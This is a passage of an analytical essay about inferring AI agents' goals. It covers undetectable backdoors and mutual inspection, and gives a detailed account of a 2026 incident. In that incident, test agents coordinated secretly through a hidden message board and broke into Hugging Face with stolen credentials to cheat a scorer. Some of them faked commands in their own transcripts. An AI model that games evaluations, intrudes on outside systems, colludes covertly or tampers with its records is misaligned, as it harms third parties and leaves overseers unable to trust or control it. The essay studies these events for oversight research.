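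Anyone who has an obfuscated agent can still run it and watch what it does. If its goal affects its ordinary behaviour, testers can discover this as they would with any other agent, but they can't confirm their suspicions by reading the code. Obfuscation would deny auditors the access that helped three of the four teams in the 2025 game, leaving them in the fourth team's position.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible test will detect, even with full access to the model. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove such behaviour without detecting it. The 2024 proofs apply when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, but nobody has shown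 that the correct answers in a language model's work do so.

Hidden behaviour of this kind depends on a secret that someone outside the model keeps, so it is an exception to the claim that an agent must carry its own key. But it protects that person's intention. A model that pursues a goal of its own in everyday work can't rely on an outsider to supply the secret each time, so the 2022 proof doesn't show that such a goal could stay hidden from a full inspection.

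### Agents that inspect each other

Two agents may want to be inspected if inspection helps them avoid a fight. Clifton's remedy for private information was to let copies of two AI systems examine each other and report only what a bargain requires. But even a short report can reveal a lot. In Fearon's example, two sides divide $100. If a war would be worth $30 to agent A and $45 to agent B, peace leaves them an extra $25 to share.

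If the copies propose splitting this gain equally, A gets $42.50. That is $12.50 more than war is worth to A, so A can work out that the whole gain is $25 and that war is worth $45 to B. The copies could instead report only that getting $50 each is better than war for both sides. A would learn only that war is worth less than $50 to B, and the two agents could still make peace.

The copies could meet inside a sealed computer that releases the report and deletes everything else, but both sides would have to trust the computer. Cryptography offers a way to avoid this. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without telling each other, or anyone else, how much they had. But such methods don't check that the millionaires are telling the truth, and they wouldn't stop A from exaggerating what it expects from a war. The copies therefore have to examine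 the agents themselves.

An agent with public weights and a private instruction would be the easiest kind to examine. B's copy could compare A's weights with the published file and then read the instruction. To show that it hadn't written a friendlier instruction for the inspection, A could publish a hash of the real one beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. Before hashing the instruction, A would need to add a long random number to it. Otherwise, B could hash every goal on its list of guesses and look for a match.

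If the goal is in the weights, the copies would have to carry out an audit, and today's automated auditors are not good enough for this. An auditor that flags half of all models without hidden goals would prevent many bargains between peaceful agents, and one that misses most hidden goals would provide little protection. More capable systems may be better at examining each other than Claude Haiku 4.5 was at examining Llama. But an inspection shows only what an agent was like when the copy was made, and an owner who keeps the goal in a text file can change it a minute later.

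## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: inferring agents' purpose from their records

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators knew in unusual detail what hundreds of AI agents had done, but they still had to work out why. They could even read the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Analysts trying to work out Sadat's or Putin's intentions had no such record.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, on tens of thousands of agents at once. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone but had found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files,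 and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face's systems, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Who could see what

Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't yet know which language model powered the agents. The agents had used other people's credentials and other companies' services, so their actions didn't point directly to OpenAI.

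On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. The attack had been over for a week when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

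OpenAI had the evidence to find out sooner. On 9 July, almost two days before the first break-in, an agent asked on the message board whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. The board was on a server in OpenAI's research network, and many messages were in abbreviated but readable English. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that staff had linked suspicious activity to an earlier message board on 27 June but had advised that the evaluation could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the agents' communication was.

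Evidence of the plan existed before the agents carried it out, but nobody who could have stopped them read it in time. Anyone could buy a satellite picture of the Russian camps around Ukraine, but only OpenAI could read the agents' messages, and only Hugging Face could see the break-in that followed.

### Answers or the scorer

After reconstructing about 17,600 of the agents' actions, Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat in this way. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, OpenAI also described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

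Wijk and colleagues disagreed and thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Their reasons depend on how the test worked. To pass, an agent had to capture a "flag", a secret string of characters, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. For many programs this was probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

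Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would examine each agent's record and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. An agent that only wanted the answer would have looked at its own flag, but some agents avoided looking because they thought a flag appearing too early in the record would disqualify them.

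Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. A stolen solution might still have shown them a legitimate way to capture the flag, but information about the scorer could have helped them even if there was none, by showing how to make a fake solution look real.

The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, it didn't examine the records, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it had calculated. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would have struggled to explain the attack. French analysts had a similar problem in early 2022, when they understood the weaknesses of Russia's plan better than Putin did.

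### How good the evidence was

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The transcripts contained each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. To check whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in their set, although a few matches were only probable. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

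They then looked at 100 agents that had joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Other AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and listed every reason they could find for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
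| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution but might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt.

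They hadn't had time to check the classifications carefully. The 100 agents had also joined an attack that was already under way, and the agents that started it may have had different reasons. The search for credentials began with an agent that was trying to open a restricted collection of records from a similar test.

The AI analysts were a source of doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as an analyst, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, while an unreleased research model powered the rest. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that Wijk and colleagues didn't notice for some time. They couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, and they said they were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

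Some of the agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had faked at least one command or its result. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they couldn't rule out better fakes. The agents' written reasoning may have been more reliable evidence of their purpose than their recorded actions, although the reverse is usually true. The agents wanted to fool a scorer they expected to examine their actions, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

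The agents' behaviour during the attack also gives some support to the scorer explanation. One agent, which had coordinated hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in the test. It sent agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. An agent that wanted stolen answers would have had good reason to keep searching the private datasets.

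Both reports agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the tasks as intended, but they differ on how the attack was supposed to help. The scorer explanation seems better supported, because it accounts for why agents that could already calculate their flags kept looking for something else. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they didn't discuss the difference.

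The attack also ended before anyone saw the agents use the stolen data to pass the test, which could have confirmed their purpose. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even with a complete record, an observer may be unable to tell which of two goals an agent has. Suppose one agent wants a solution to its task and another wants the scorer's code. A locked file is equally likely to contain either one. Each agent can open the file or take a safer option worth 0.4 to it. If finding what it wants is worth 1, opening the file is worth 0.5 to each agent, so both will open it. If each run ends there, an observer could record a million runs without finding any difference between the two agents.

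The two agents behave differently only when the situation changes. If both learn that the file now has a 90% chance of containing a solution, opening it is worth 0.9 to the solution-seeker but only 0.1 to the code-seeker, which will take the safer option instead. An observer can learn more about the agents' goals from this one new situation than from many more runs of the old one.

Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They represented a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent might take, and worked out which reward functions an observer can't tell apart even with unlimited data. Some of them, like those in the example, come apart when the environment changes. Others never do. To construct one of these, give every situation s a number Φ(s), and change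 the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on a reward that comes one step later. Over a long series of steps, the Φ terms cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting situation. That term is the same for every plan, so the best plan is still the best. For example, with no discount, an agent that gains ten points for stealing a password and loses them when the run ends will behave exactly like one that gets no points for passwords.

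These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions, for instance by always choosing the best action. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They modelled an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour, and showed that many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

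Three such pairs would fit everything the agents did to Hugging Face. The agents may have wanted to do exactly what they did and been good at it. They may have wanted the opposite and chosen the worst possible action every time. Or they may have had no preferences and followed fixed rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't rule out the strange explanations by favouring simpler ones. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that the strange pairs are almost as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions, and can't get this assumption from the agent's behaviour alone.

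People constantly make such assumptions about one another and are often right. We can dismiss the idea that 700 agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to stay out, but it is harder to dismiss the possibility that they were following learned rules. OpenAI found that its research model was sometimes rewarded in training for using tools in unintended ways, and that its agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some of them may have learned to try every available system whenever a task stalled, without any further aim.

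### Access as a warning

Credentials and computing power are useful for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would therefore tend to acquire resources. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best for an idealised agent to keep more options open. Language models are not ideal planners, but two-thirds of the agents in the sample had shown interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers thought that earlier agents' logs might be useful even if those agents had all failed.

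An action that serves many goals can be a strong warning sign without revealing the aim behind it. Suppose 1% of the sessions on a company's servers are hostile. Intruders copy the company's credentials in half of the hostile sessions, while legitimate users do so in only one session in 1,000. If someone copies the credentials, the chance that the session is hostile rises from 1% to about 83%. But if spies, blackmailers, saboteurs and test cheats all copy credentials equally often, the copying doesn't help an observer tell which of them is responsible, so the intruder's aim has the perfect secrecy that Shannon defined for messages.

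Defenders can often respond without knowing an intruder's aim. Hugging Face, for example, replaced stolen credentials before anyone had connected the attack with a test. Knowing the aim matters more for predicting what the intruder will do next. A saboteur would have used the agents' access to delete data or shut down machines. One agent found that it could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to because this wasn't part of its task and seemed unethical. It still kept using the stolen credentials.

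### Whether language models have goals to find

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test a program that detects deception, researchers need examples in which they are sure that a model was trying to deceive someone. Smith and colleagues argued that such examples are very hard to find because it is unclear which goals and beliefs a language model has.

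They treated a goal or belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps us predict what the system will do. If we know two of an agent's desires, beliefs and actions, we can often infer the third. With animals, we can usually assume they want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out what they believe from their actions. With language models, we often know neither what they want nor what they believe, so the same action can have many explanations. Several descriptions of a model's goals and beliefs may also predict its behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

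A model's beliefs also seem to change easily with the text it receives. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon this identity, though it almost always dropped fictional roles when they told it to stop pretending. A false statement might therefore be a lie, part of a role, or something the prompt has led the model to treat as true.

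Smith and colleagues suggested a good reply to part of this argument. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two statements and no obvious way to tell which one reflects its beliefs. An agent that writes code or uses a computer can also do something that conflicts with what it has said. But complicated tasks allow more explanations for such a conflict. They gave the example of a model that would have been penalized for mentioning loan applicants' nationality. It had learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically without mentioning nationality. The model might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit that earned rewards.

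They recommended changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to think it needs to go out, or because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation.

By this standard, some of the agents in the July attack did more than repeat a habit. One proposed leaving behind small programs that would report on the scorer after an agent had finished. It prepared one itself, but then decided the information wasn't worth the risk to its own task and deleted the program minutes before finishing.

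The agents' apparent generosity is harder to interpret. Several sacrificed their own runs to test ideas for the others, and Wijk and colleagues found many statements about helping "peers". But many of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents, which may have led it to treat their requests as instructions.

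The most useful test would be to run the agents again and tell them truthfully that the scorer doesn't examine their records. If they submitted the flags they had calculated and stopped, this would strongly support the scorer explanation. If they kept searching Hugging Face, the explanation would need revising. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had stopped running on 25 July.

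In a new version of the evaluation, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This fits Smith and colleagues' view that a model's behaviour depends heavily on context, but it doesn't show the agents' purpose in July.

Anyone who still has the research model's weights could run the missing test, although the audits of models with hidden goals show that even full access often isn't enough. The test might also find no single purpose. Many agents joined with only the broad aim of finding something useful and, like a leader who hasn't decided whether to invade, may not have decided what to do with it.
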